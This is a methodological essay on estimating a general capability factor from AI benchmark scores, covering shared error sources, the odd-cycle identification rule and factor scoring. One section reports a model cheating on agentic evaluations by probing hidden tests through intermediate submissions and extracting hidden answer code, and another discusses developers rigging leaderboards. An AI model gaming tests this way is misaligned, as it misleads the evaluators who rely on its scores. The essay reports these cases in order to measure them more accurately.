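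If preparation had mostly helped the same models on many benchmarks, equalising it should have lowered the agreement. Agreement rose instead, which suggests that most differences in preparation were specific to one benchmark, although some pairs with a common format may still share an error. However, fine-tuning changes the quantity being measured, from what a model can do now to what it can do with practice. The result also depends on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one model on different reasoning datasets can give substantially different scores. The training data that come with MMLU focus on reading comprehension, which is not what the test measures.

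Some developers may go further and put benchmarks into the training data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses a developer who does this with a chosen subset of a leaderboard's datasets. If the leaderboard combines rankings rather than raw scores, the developer's best strategy is always to gain as much as possible on every chosen dataset. Every pair of scores in the subset would then share an error. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't establish how often developers do this, but it shows that they have a motive to raise several scores together.

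Training can also push two errors in opposite directions. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied over 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and separated a general factor from the abilities specific to each benchmark. Models with a chat template, a sign of tuning to follow instructions, had higher estimated ability specific to IFEval, an instruction-following test (+1.82 on the scale of the fitted abilities), and lower ability specific to MuSR, a reasoning test (−1.03). These are associations, and the MuSR estimate was much less stable than the IFEval one. If the effects are real, such tuning gives the two benchmarks a negative error covariance, so their scores will correlate less than they would from the general factor alone.

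### A common harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules an AI model has to discover by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

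| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting, from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Mixing harnesses can badly distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

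OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the mechanism in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

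ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. An evaluator who wants one of these quantities but uses the harness for the other introduces an error into that one measure. The error is shared only if other benchmarks in the table use a harness with the same limitation, and if that limitation hurts some models more than others.

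There is some reason to expect this. OpenAI says it previously traced surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores and doesn't name the benchmark or report the size of the effect. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides better evidence that harnesses are widely shared, since it uses a single general-purpose harness on eight of its nine benchmarks.

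The choice of harness seems to matter much more on some benchmarks than on others. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks, where 1 means perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, but only 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.58, but even the top of that range is poor agreement.

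### A common AI grader

Many open-ended questions have no single correct wording, so evaluators often use an AI model to grade the answers. Suppose the grader is biased toward confident writing. It gives credit to 20% of the wrong answers from model X, which writes confidently, and to 5% of those from model Y. If both models get 60% of the questions right, X scores 68% and Y scores 62%. On a harder benchmark where both get 30% right, the same grader gives X 44% and Y about 34%. X scores higher on both benchmarks although they are equally capable.

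A grader of this kind is a shared source of error for all the benchmarks it marks. It doesn't affect multiple-choice tests or programming tasks that are checked by running the code. An AI model that simulates a person in a test could cause a similar error. In τ-bench Airline, for example, an AI model plays a customer who asks the tested model to change a booking. If several benchmarks used the same simulated customer, models that happened to respond well to its manner would score higher on all of them.

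This source of error is on the list because of its mechanism, and the figures for X and Y are invented. To measure the real effect, an evaluator could have people or a different AI model regrade a sample of answers from each benchmark, then check whether the same AI models lose marks on several benchmarks. An overall difference in strictness between graders would not count as a shared error here.

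### Cheating on agentic tasks

An AI model with access to tools may score well without doing the task. METR (2026) observed this in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

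The model's estimated time horizon at a 50% success rate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

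All three figures concern the same measure, though the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. In a score table, a poor choice among them would put an error only in the column for METR's time horizons. The error becomes shared if the same model also cheats on other benchmarks. That is plausible wherever a model can reach hidden tests or answers, but a model without tools can't cheat in the same way on a multiple-choice test. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats, so even two programming benchmarks may not be affected equally.

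When models can cheat on two benchmarks, the scoring rules determine the sign of the resulting error covariance. If both benchmarks give credit for cheating, models that cheat often score higher on both, and the errors correlate positively. If one gives credit and the other counts cheating as a failure, cheating raises one score and lowers the other, so the errors correlate negatively. An evaluator should therefore record how each benchmark scores cheating as well as whether cheating is possible.

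### Related AI models

Rows of the score table can also depend on one another, which is a separate problem from the dependence between columns discussed so far. Rows for one model at different effort settings are related, and so are rows for a fine-tuned model and the model it started from, because the fine-tuned model inherits most of its abilities. Related rows contain less information than the same number of rows for unrelated models.

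A standard approximation gives a rough idea of how much less. If *n* rows form groups of *m* related rows, and rows in the same group correlate at *r*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent rows. Four AI models with six effort settings each make 24 rows. With a correlation of 0.9 within each model, these are worth only 24 / 5.5, or about 4.4. The formula is for estimating an average, so it is only a guide when the aim is to estimate correlations, but an evaluator who treats the 24 rows as independent will clearly be overconfident.

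The problem is common in published data. The 54 models in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data include different effort settings of the same model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins the settings of one model with a line, which makes the relationship visible. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues report that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. The contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture. Some of that 9% may reflect real skill in training models rather than error, but it still means that entries from one contributor resemble one another.

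Even models from different companies aren't fully independent. Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on its predecessors and to score well on known benchmarks, a feedback loop that psychological testing lacks. Competing developers who work towards the same benchmarks may therefore produce models with similar patterns of strengths without sharing code or data.

Rows for related models can magnify an error that benchmarks share. Suppose that only one of eleven unrelated AI models saw the leaked pages behind A and B, and that it gained 0.63 standard deviations on each benchmark. The formula for a leak gives an error covariance of 1/11 × 10/11 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.03. Now add nine fine-tuned versions of that model, all with the same gain. Half of the 20 rows now have the gain, and the covariance rises to 0.10, although they all come from one leak. Keeping one row per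 base model would prevent this, but it would also discard information about fine-tuning.

### Drawing up the list

For each benchmark, the evaluator can record where the questions came from, when they became public, the answer format, the harness and its settings, the grader, and whether a model with tools could access the answers. If two benchmarks share an entry, they are a candidate pair. The evaluator lists the pair if what they share could plausibly affect some AI models' scores more than others'.

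In a hypothetical suite of five benchmarks, a science quiz and a history quiz are both multiple-choice and use questions from the same website. An essay test and a web-research test use the same AI grader. The web-research test also shares a harness with a software-repair test, and in both tests a model could find the answers in files that the designers meant to hide.

| | History quiz | Essay test | Web research | Software repair |
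|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Science quiz** | leak, format | none known | none known | none known |
| **History quiz** | | none known | none known | none known |
| **Essay test** | | | grader | none known |
| **Web research** | | | | harness, cheating |

Three of the ten pairs have a known common cause. No common cause is known for the other seven, but their errors may still be correlated. When Hardy, Reuel and colleagues reassigned questions to benchmarks at random, their more flexible models could still fit well, which suggests that related errors are not confined to individual benchmarks. Treating the errors in the seven pairs as independent is therefore an assumption that the evaluator has yet to test.

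## Checking whether the scores can identify the factor

Using the list of candidate pairs, an evaluator can decide which errors to treat as independent and which to let correlate. Each correlation allowed adds an unknown to the statistical model, and with too many unknowns the scores no longer determine the loadings. A parameter is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely, provided the model's assumptions hold. It is best to check identification before fitting the model, because software may return plausible loadings even when the model isn't identified, and testing more AI models won't fix the problem.

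The data are one table of scores, with no dates. The usual fit uses only the variances and covariances of the scores, so "unlimited data" means knowing those exactly, as if we had scores from infinitely many AI models. That would determine the loadings and error variances, but each model's factor value would still be somewhat uncertain because each model takes only a few benchmarks.

### Two benchmarks are too few

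Suppose the evaluator has only A and B, and their errors are independent. The correlation between the two scores, 0.72, is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 fit, but so do 0.75 and 0.96, and A's loading could be anything from 0.72 to 1. If the evaluator assumes the loadings are equal, both must be √0.72, or about 0.85. That assumption is false in the running example, but the evaluator could not detect this from the scores on A and B.

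Benchmark C adds two more correlations, 0.63 with A and 0.56 with B. Now the evaluator can solve for A's loading:

loading_A² = r_AB × r_AC / r_BC

The loadings of B and C each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves A's squared loading, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so A's loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives squared loadings of 0.64 for B and 0.49 for C. Subtracting each squared loading from the variance of its score gives the error variance. Reversing the sign of all three loadings would fit equally well, but the usual normalisation rules that out. Some analysts instead set A's loading to 1 and estimate the factor's variance. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show that the same ratio of covariances then gives that variance.

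Salgueiro, Smith and McDonald (2006), in *Connections between single-factor analysis and graphical Gaussian models*, credit Anderson and Rubin with the general result that, with independent errors, the one-factor model is identified exactly when at least three loadings are non-zero. They also list the conditions the correlations must meet. The ratio above is a share of variance, so it must lie between 0 and 1. If A correlated at 0.8 with both B and C while B and C correlated at only 0.5, the ratio would be 1.28, and no one-factor model with independent errors could produce those correlations. Correlations among three benchmarks can therefore rule out the model, but only in fairly extreme cases.

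A loading can be non-zero and still be too small to identify the factor in practice. Suppose C's loading is 0.05, so that it correlates at 0.045 with A and 0.04 with B. Even with 2,500 AI models, the standard error of such a small correlation is about 0.02. If the evaluator estimates r_BC as 0.06, the formula gives A a squared loading of 0.54; if the estimate is 0.02, it gives an impossible 1.62. Kenny warns in his guide to identification that a model identified in principle may not be identified in practice. Krijnen (2020) states in *Some Remarks to Using Single Factor Analysis as a Measurement Model* that the usual large-sample theory for the estimates holds only if three loadings stay clear of zero.

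### Why counting isn't enough

A quick check is to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns. A table with *n* benchmarks gives *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 covariances, each of which supplies one equation. With independent errors, the model has *n* loadings and *n* error variances to estimate. Two benchmarks give 3 equations for 4 unknowns, three give 6 for 6, and four give 10 for 8. The number of surplus equations is *n*(*n* − 3)/2, so by this count an evaluator could allow two error covariances with four benchmarks and five error covariances with five benchmarks.

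If only the errors of A and B may be correlated, the running example has 10 equations for 9 unknowns, so it meets the counting condition. The observed correlation of 0.82 between A and B can no longer be used to find their loadings, but their correlations with C and D can. A's squared loading is the product of its correlations with C and D, divided by the correlation between C and D, which gives 0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42 = 0.81. The same calculation for B gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The factor therefore accounts for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the correlation between A and B, and the shared error accounts for the remaining 0.10. This split is correct only if the other five pairs of errors are uncorrelated.

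If C and D also share an error, the model is not identified, even though it has 10 equations for 10 unknowns. For example, when all four loadings are 0.8 and both error covariances are 0.10, the two solutions below imply the same correlations, apart from rounding.

| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings of A and B | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Loadings of C and D | 0.80 | 0.762 |
| Error covariance of A and B | 0.10 | 0.034 |
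| Error covariance of C and D | 0.10 | 0.160 |
| Correlation within each pair | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Correlation between the pairs | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An evaluator can multiply the loadings of A and B by any number close to 1 and divide those of C and D by the same number. The products of loadings across the pairs stay at 0.64, and the error covariances change to keep the correlations within the pairs at 0.74. The choice of solution affects how AI models rank, because the best factor score weights all four benchmarks equally under the first solution but gives A and B almost twice the weight of C and D under the second. An AI model that does well on A and B would tie with one that does equally well on C and D under the first solution, but would score clearly higher under the second.

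Error correlations must lie between −1 and 1, which limits the error covariances and so confines each loading to between 0.69 and 0.93. If the evaluator is also confident that neither error covariance is negative, the range narrows to between 0.74 and 0.86. That may be precise enough for some purposes, but effects such as instruction tuning can make errors covary negatively.

### The odd-cycle rule

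A graph shows which patterns work. It has one node for each benchmark, and an edge joins two nodes if the evaluator assumes that their errors are uncorrelated. Each edge supplies one clean equation, in which the covariance of the two scores is the product of their loadings. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(loading_i) + ln(loading_j) = ln(covariance_ij)

If some loadings are negative, the same equation holds for their absolute values.

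A cycle is a path along edges that returns to its starting point, and it is odd if it passes through an odd number of nodes. In the triangle A–C–D, adding the equations for A–C and A–D and subtracting the one for C–D cancels the loadings of C and D and leaves 2 × ln(loading_A). This is the three-benchmark formula in another form. Once we know A's loading, we can use each edge to find the loading at its other end, and continue until we have the loading of every benchmark connected to the triangle.

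An even cycle doesn't determine the loadings. Going round the square A–C–B–D and alternately adding and subtracting the equations cancels all four loadings. This leaves the condition r_AC × r_BD = r_AD × r_BC, which the evaluator can test but can't use to find a loading. More generally, the nodes of a connected graph without odd cycles divide into two groups, with edges only between the groups. Raising every log loading in one group and lowering every log loading in the other by the same amount leaves all the sums unchanged.

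Non-zero loadings are identified, up to sign, exactly when every connected part of the graph contains an odd cycle. A benchmark whose error may correlate with the errors of all the others has no edges, so it forms a part with no cycle and its loading is not identified. The table applies this rule to four benchmarks.

| Errors allowed to correlate | Remaining edges | Odd cycle | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
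| None | All six | A–B–C, among others | Yes |
| A with B | All except A–B | A–C–D and B–C–D | Yes |
| A with B, and A with C | A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D | B–C–D | Yes |
| A with B, and C with D | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | None | No |

The third and fourth patterns have the same number of unknowns, but only the third is identified. In the third pattern, the correlations among B, C and D give D's loading as 0.6. Dividing A's correlation with D, 0.54, by 0.6 then gives A's loading as 0.9.

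Elena Stanghellini proved in 1997 that a condition of this kind is sufficient, and Paola Vicard's *On the Identification of a Single-Factor Model with Correlated Residuals* (2000) proved that it is also necessary. Their results concern zeros in the inverse of the error covariance matrix. A zero there means that two errors are uncorrelated when all the other errors are held fixed, which is different from being uncorrelated outright. *On identification of multi-factor models with correlated residuals* (2004) restated the conditions for the covariance matrix itself. An evaluator needs this version if the list of shared causes records which errors have nothing in common. Stanghellini and Wermuth's *On the identification of path analysis models with one hidden variable* (2005) showed that satisfying either version is enough.

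A model that fails the covariance version of the condition occasionally passes the inverse version. For example, if five benchmarks are published one after another, and each inherits part of the previous one's error and adds some of its own, all ten pairs of errors are correlated and the covariance graph has no edges. But the errors of the first, third and fifth benchmarks are uncorrelated once we hold the second and fourth fixed, so these three form a triangle in the graph for the inverse, and the other two connect to it. An evaluator would need good reason to assume that errors follow such a strict chain.

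Identification "up to sign" can leave more than one sign undetermined when the graph has separate parts. Suppose six benchmarks form two triangles, with independent errors within each triangle and possibly correlated errors between benchmarks in different triangles. The size of every loading is identified, but the signs in one triangle can reverse independently of those in the other. Assuming that all loadings are positive fixes this. A more serious problem is that the error covariances can absorb any correlation between the two triangles, so we can't tell from the data whether both triangles measure the same factor or two unrelated ones.

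### Finding the edge that matters

Researchers who compare weather and climate data arrived at the odd-cycle condition by a separate route. Vogel and Ménard (2023), in *How far can the statistical error estimation problem be closed by collocated*, data, consider several datasets that measure one quantity in the same units, so there are no loadings to estimate. If two datasets have independent errors, the variance of their difference is the sum of their error variances. Each pair therefore gives a sum of two unknowns, just as the logarithms do, and an odd cycle is again what separates them. The cycle doesn't have to be a triangle. A ring of five benchmarks also works, and in the one-factor model the loading of benchmark 1 comes from

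loading_1² = r_12 × r_34 × r_51 / (r_23 × r_45)

Vogel and Ménard advise building the basic cycle from the pairs whose independence is most credible, because a mistake there affects every later estimate. They then attach each further dataset to the one it is least likely to share an error with.

This advice is useful for the hypothetical suite of two quizzes, an essay test, a web-research test and a software-repair test. Excluding the three suspect pairs from the ten possible pairs leaves seven edges. The science quiz, the essay test and the software-repair test form a triangle, and the other two benchmarks connect to it, so the loadings are identified. But every odd cycle in the graph uses the edge between the essay test and the software-repair test. If the evaluator learned that the AI grader of the essays also marks the software repairs, that edge would have to be removed. All the remaining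 edges would run between the quizzes and the other three tests, and the loadings would no longer be identified. Counting unknowns would not reveal the problem, because there would be only 14 for 15 variances and covariances. The evaluator should therefore look much harder for a shared cause of errors in this pair than in the other six.

An edge also requires data. If hardly any AI models have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, the evaluator can't estimate the covariance between the two scores, even if their errors are independent. The graph for a table as sparse as Epoch's should therefore include only pairs of benchmarks that enough AI models have taken.

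### Two blocks fail and three pass

Shared causes of error often affect a whole group of benchmarks. All the multiple-choice tests in a suite may benefit from practice with the format, and all the agentic tests may run through one harness. The cautious approach is to let errors correlate freely within each group and assume they are independent only between groups.

The loadings cannot be identified from two blocks, because every edge runs from one block to the other and so every cycle is even. Two blocks of five benchmarks give 55 variances and covariances for 40 unknowns, but the evaluator can still scale up all the loadings in one block and scale down those in the other by the same factor without changing the fit. Adding benchmarks to either block does not help, because the new equations allow the same rescaling.

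Three blocks are enough to identify every loading, however strongly the errors correlate within blocks, because each benchmark forms a triangle with one benchmark from each of the other two blocks. If *a*, *b* and *c* form such a triangle, the squared loading of *a* is r_ab × r_ac / r_bc, as with three single benchmarks. The third block in a suite can be quite small, but it must differ from the other two in its source of questions, harness, format and grader, and its loadings must not be close to zero.

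If a third block isn't available, a restriction on the loadings can take its place. The double measurement rule in a list from the University of Toronto allows correlated errors within each of two sets of measurements if all loadings equal 1. In the one-factor model, knowing the ratio between one loading in the first block and one in the second is enough, because this ratio fixes the number by which the loadings could otherwise be scaled. For instance, a developer might have two versions of a benchmark with equivalent questions and run one in each block. It would then be reasonable to assume that their loadings are equal, but two blocks alone can't test that assumption.

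Another option is to assume that a single cause produces all the correlated errors within a block, usually represented as a method factor, an extra latent variable that affects only that block. This may not help if the blocks are small. *Unidentified Bi-factor model* (2021) examines six indicators with one general factor and two specific factors, each of which affects three indicators. The model is unidentified even though it has 27 equations, including those for the means, and only 24 unknowns. Three indicators have only three covariances among themselves, and a method factor with three free loadings can generally account for whatever part of these the general factor leaves unexplained. A block of four has six covariances but only four method loadings, so the general factor's share is usually identified. The exception is when the method loadings are proportional to the general factor's loadings.

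### Identified doesn't mean correct

The odd-cycle rule assumes that the evaluator knows which pairs of scores share errors. If the evaluator chooses the wrong pairs, the model may be identified and fit perfectly but still give the wrong loadings. In the running example, the true error covariance is between A and B, but a model that instead allows one between C and D reproduces all six correlations exactly.

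| | Shared error between A and B | Shared error between C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of A | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Loading of B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loading of C | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Loading of D | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Error covariance | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both models have 9 unknowns for 10 equations, which leaves one condition to test, r_AC × r_BD = r_AD × r_BC. Because that condition is the same for both, scores from more AI systems could not tell the two models apart. The evaluator has to rely on knowing that A and B draw on the same web pages and that C and D have nothing comparable in common.

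A fifth benchmark can settle the question if its errors are independent of all the others. If this benchmark, E, has a loading of 0.5, it correlates with A, B and C at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. Under the model with a shared error between C and D, the errors of A, B and E are independent, so A's squared loading is 0.82 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.92. The errors of A, C and E are also independent under this model, which gives 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81 for the same squared loading. These values conflict, so the model is wrong.

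Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2021), in *Quadruple collocation analysis of in-situ, scatterometer, and NWP winds*, met the same problem with four sources of ocean wind data: two satellite instruments, buoys and a weather forecast. They estimated two error covariances along with the other unknowns. They found that 12 of the 15 ways to choose the two pairs of sources can be solved. The odd-cycle rule explains the three failures, where the two pairs have no source in common. Each of the 12 solvable choices gave a different solution.

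Applying all 12 choices to the running example gives a loading for A of 0.90 in five cases, 0.96 in six and 1.025 in one. A loading of 1.025 is impossible because the factor would explain more than all of A's variance. The other 11 choices fit exactly. Vogelzang and Stoffelen also proved that if one solution's error covariances are subtracted from the observed covariances, all the solvable choices agree on that solution. This agreement doesn't confirm the solution, because subtracting the error covariances of any other solution would make the choices agree on that one instead. The spread before the subtraction is more informative because it shows how much the answer depends on which scores the evaluator assumes have shared errors.

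### An error common to every benchmark

Some shared errors may affect the whole suite. Suppose that developers differ in how much general benchmark practice they give their models, and that practice raises each score in proportion to its loading. The equation for a benchmark becomes

score_i = loading_i × (capability + practice) + error_i

Capability and practice affect the scores only through their sum, so the fitted factor is that sum. If capability contributes 80% of its variance and independent practice contributes the other 20%, the factor correlates with capability at √0.8, or about 0.89. The benchmarks' loadings on the sum can still be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which gives exactly the same correlations between benchmarks as in the original example. Their loadings on capability alone are lower, at 0.80, 0.72, 0.63 and 0.54, but the scores can't show whether the factor is capability alone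 or capability plus practice. Adding more AI models, or more benchmarks that practice affects in the same way, won't resolve this.

Practice correlates every pair of errors, so the graph for capability alone has no edges. Adding one clean benchmark, meaning one that practice doesn't affect and whose errors are independent of all the others, doesn't fix this. It has an edge to each of the other benchmarks, but they have none among themselves, so there is no cycle. Two clean benchmarks are enough, because they also have an edge to each other and form a triangle with every benchmark in the suite. Suppose both have a loading of 0.7 on capability. They correlate with each other at 0.49 and with A at about 0.56, so A's squared loading on capability is 0.65, or 80% of 0.81. An evaluator who worries about general practice should commission at least two clean benchmarks, preferably from different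 people.

Exact proportionality is a special case. If practice raised all scores equally despite their different loadings, the correlations would not fit the one-factor pattern, and a second factor would show up with enough benchmarks. The evaluator would then have to work out which factor is capability.

### Several factors and rotation

Adding factors makes the loadings harder to identify, even when the remaining errors are independent. There is a limit on how many factors a given number of benchmarks can support. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, cite a result that Shapiro conjectured in 1985 and that Bekker and ten Berge proved in 1997. With *n* benchmarks, the error variances are identified for almost all parameter values if the number of factors is below

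(2*n* + 1 − √(8*n* + 1)) / 2

The formula gives 1.6 for four benchmarks, so they support one factor. Five or six benchmarks support two, and ten support five. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because three benchmarks are enough for one factor even though they are exactly at the limit.

Below the limit, the data determine how much of each benchmark's variance the factors explain together, but not the factors themselves. Suppose one factor is capability and the other is practice with multiple-choice questions. A proof-writing test loads 0.8 on capability and 0 on practice, and a quiz loads 0.6 and 0.5. The covariance between the two scores is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.48. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees changes the proof test's loadings to 0.57 and −0.57, and the quiz's to 0.78 and −0.07. The covariance is still 0.48, but both factors are now mixtures of capability and practice.

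This freedom is called rotation. Cui and Xu (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* that fixing *K* factors takes at least *K*² constraints. With one factor, only its scale has to be fixed. With two factors, setting both variances to 1 and the correlation between the factors to zero supplies three of the four constraints. The fourth comes from assuming that multiple-choice practice has no effect on the proof test. This assumption gives the factors their meaning, and it has to come from knowledge of how the tests work.

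### Using more than covariances

All of these results use only variances and covariances. For normally distributed scores, the means and covariances describe the distribution completely, so nothing else in the data could help. Other features of the scores carry information when the factors aren't normally distributed. Zhang and colleagues note that if the factors are independent and non-normal, the loadings are identified apart from the order and scale of the factors, so rotation is no longer a problem.

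*Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (Hu, 2025) combines this idea with three blocks of measurements. Errors may correlate in any way within a block, but the factors and the errors in the other two blocks must not help predict them. Hu takes one score from each block, multiplies the three scores' deviations from their means, and averages the result. With one factor, this third moment is the product of the three loadings and the factor's own third moment, which is non-zero if the factor is skewed. With several factors, it is a sum of such products. Unlike a covariance, this sum can usually be split into its terms in only one way. Under Hu's assumptions, three blocks of four benchmarks each could identify the loadings of up to five factors.

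A skewed factor can make even the two-block model identifiable. Suppose *a* and *b* come from different blocks, and the factor and the two errors are fully independent. Then the average of *a*² × *b* divided by the average of *a* × *b*² equals *a*'s loading divided by *b*'s. In the example with two correlated pairs, that ratio is 1 for the first solution and 1.10 for the second, so unlimited data would distinguish them.

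Using skewness to identify the loadings has two problems for AI benchmarks. Third moments are noisy. Even with 264 AI models, the number in Epoch's current index, the standard error of a skewness estimate is about 0.15 when the true distribution is normal. The bigger problem is that stretching the upper end of the capability scale makes the factor more skewed to the right, and the scores alone can't rule out such a stretch. An evaluator who uses this method is therefore relying partly on the choice of curve.

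## Fitting the factor and deciding how many are needed

Identification concerns what could be learned from unlimited data, but a real score table covers a few dozen or a few hundred AI models. Its correlations therefore contain sampling error, and usually no set of loadings reproduces them exactly. The evaluator finds the loadings that reproduce them most closely, then decides whether one factor is enough. The standard methods for both steps assume that errors on different benchmarks are independent.

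### Principal components and factors

Many studies of benchmark scores use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across AI models, with the squared weights constrained to add to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's variance is its eigenvalue, and when every benchmark has variance 1, the eigenvalues add to the number of benchmarks. In the running example with independent errors, the eigenvalues are 2.69, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.27, so the first component accounts for 2.69/4, or 67%, of the total variance.

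The latent factor accounts for only 57.5% of the variance, which is the average of the squared loadings 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. The principal component's share is larger because the component is a sum of the scores, so it includes part of each benchmark's own error. Factor analysis separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one. With five unrelated benchmarks, each principal component would still account for 20% of the variance, but there would be no common factor, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

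The choice may matter less for ranking AI models. In the running example, the first component gives A about 1.2 times the weight of D, while the best factor score gives A five times the weight of D. But the two scores correlate with the true factor at 0.92 and 0.94, respectively.

Factor analysis and principal components can differ more beyond the first dimension. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to 60 AI models and 44 tasks and obtained quite different dimensions and rankings. It then averaged each model's scores on all the dimensions and compared the result with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Across 13 models, the correlation was 0.73 for factor analysis and 0.28 for principal components. This is weak evidence for factor analysis, because an equal average gives a minor component as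 much weight as the first one. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either method, at 0.86.

### Finding the loadings

The usual way to fit a factor model is maximum likelihood. The software starts with trial loadings and error variances, which imply a correlation for every pair of benchmarks. It calculates how probable the observed scores would be if they came from a normal distribution with those correlations, then adjusts the trial values until no further change makes the scores more probable.

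Principal axis factoring, which Maimon and colleagues used, instead minimises the sum of squared gaps between observed and implied correlations. It counts a gap of 0.05 equally for every correlation, whereas maximum likelihood accounts for how precisely the data determine each one. With 100 AI models, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.09 if the true value is 0.3, but only 0.02 if it is 0.9. A gap of 0.05 could therefore easily be chance when the true correlation is 0.3, but would be surprising when it is 0.9.

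Maximum likelihood can also use incomplete rows, since an AI model with scores on only A and C still provides information about those two benchmarks. Ordinary principal component analysis needs a complete table, so the evaluator has to drop models with missing scores or fill those scores in.

Even the best-fitting values may fit the data badly. The Tucker–Lewis index, a common measure of fit, compares the model's misfit with that of a model in which all the benchmarks are uncorrelated. A value near 1 indicates a good fit, and Kearns gives 0.90 as the conventional minimum. A fit can also produce impossible values, such as a negative variance. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) planned to explain 12 tests through four broad abilities and a general factor above them, but abandoned that model because two of the four abilities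 had negative residual variances.

### The factor score for A, B and C

Once the loadings and error variances are known, the evaluator can estimate the factor value of a single AI model. Before seeing any scores, the model treats that value as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the errors are normal and independent, the scores change the mean and variance to

remaining variance = 1 / (1 + sum of loading_i² / error variance_i)

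factor score = remaining variance × sum of (loading_i / error variance_i) × score_i

Each benchmark's weight is proportional to its loading divided by its error variance. The benchmark's squared loading divided by its error variance measures how much information it adds.

| Benchmark | Loading | Error variance | Loading / error variance | Loading² / error variance | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
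| A | 0.9 | 0.19 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.22 | 1.78 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.37 | 0.96 | 0.17 |

The information from the three benchmarks adds up to 7.0. Adding the 1 from the starting distribution gives 8.0, so the remaining variance is 1/8.0 = 0.125 and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.35. An AI model that scores 1.5 on A, 0.5 on B and 1.0 on C gets a factor score of 0.59 × 1.5 + 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 1.0 = 1.20. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.9, which is wide given that A alone has a loading of 0.9.

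The formula pulls estimates towards the average, which makes sense because a high score is usually due partly to a favourable error. An AI model with a factor value of 1 and no errors scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the three benchmarks, which gives it a factor score of 0.875. When all models have taken the same benchmarks, the pull doesn't change their order. But if a model with the same factor value and no errors had taken only C, its factor score would be 0.49, with a remaining variance of 0.51. An evaluator who ranked these two models by factor score alone would wrongly conclude that the first is more capable, so factor scores should be reported with their standard errors.

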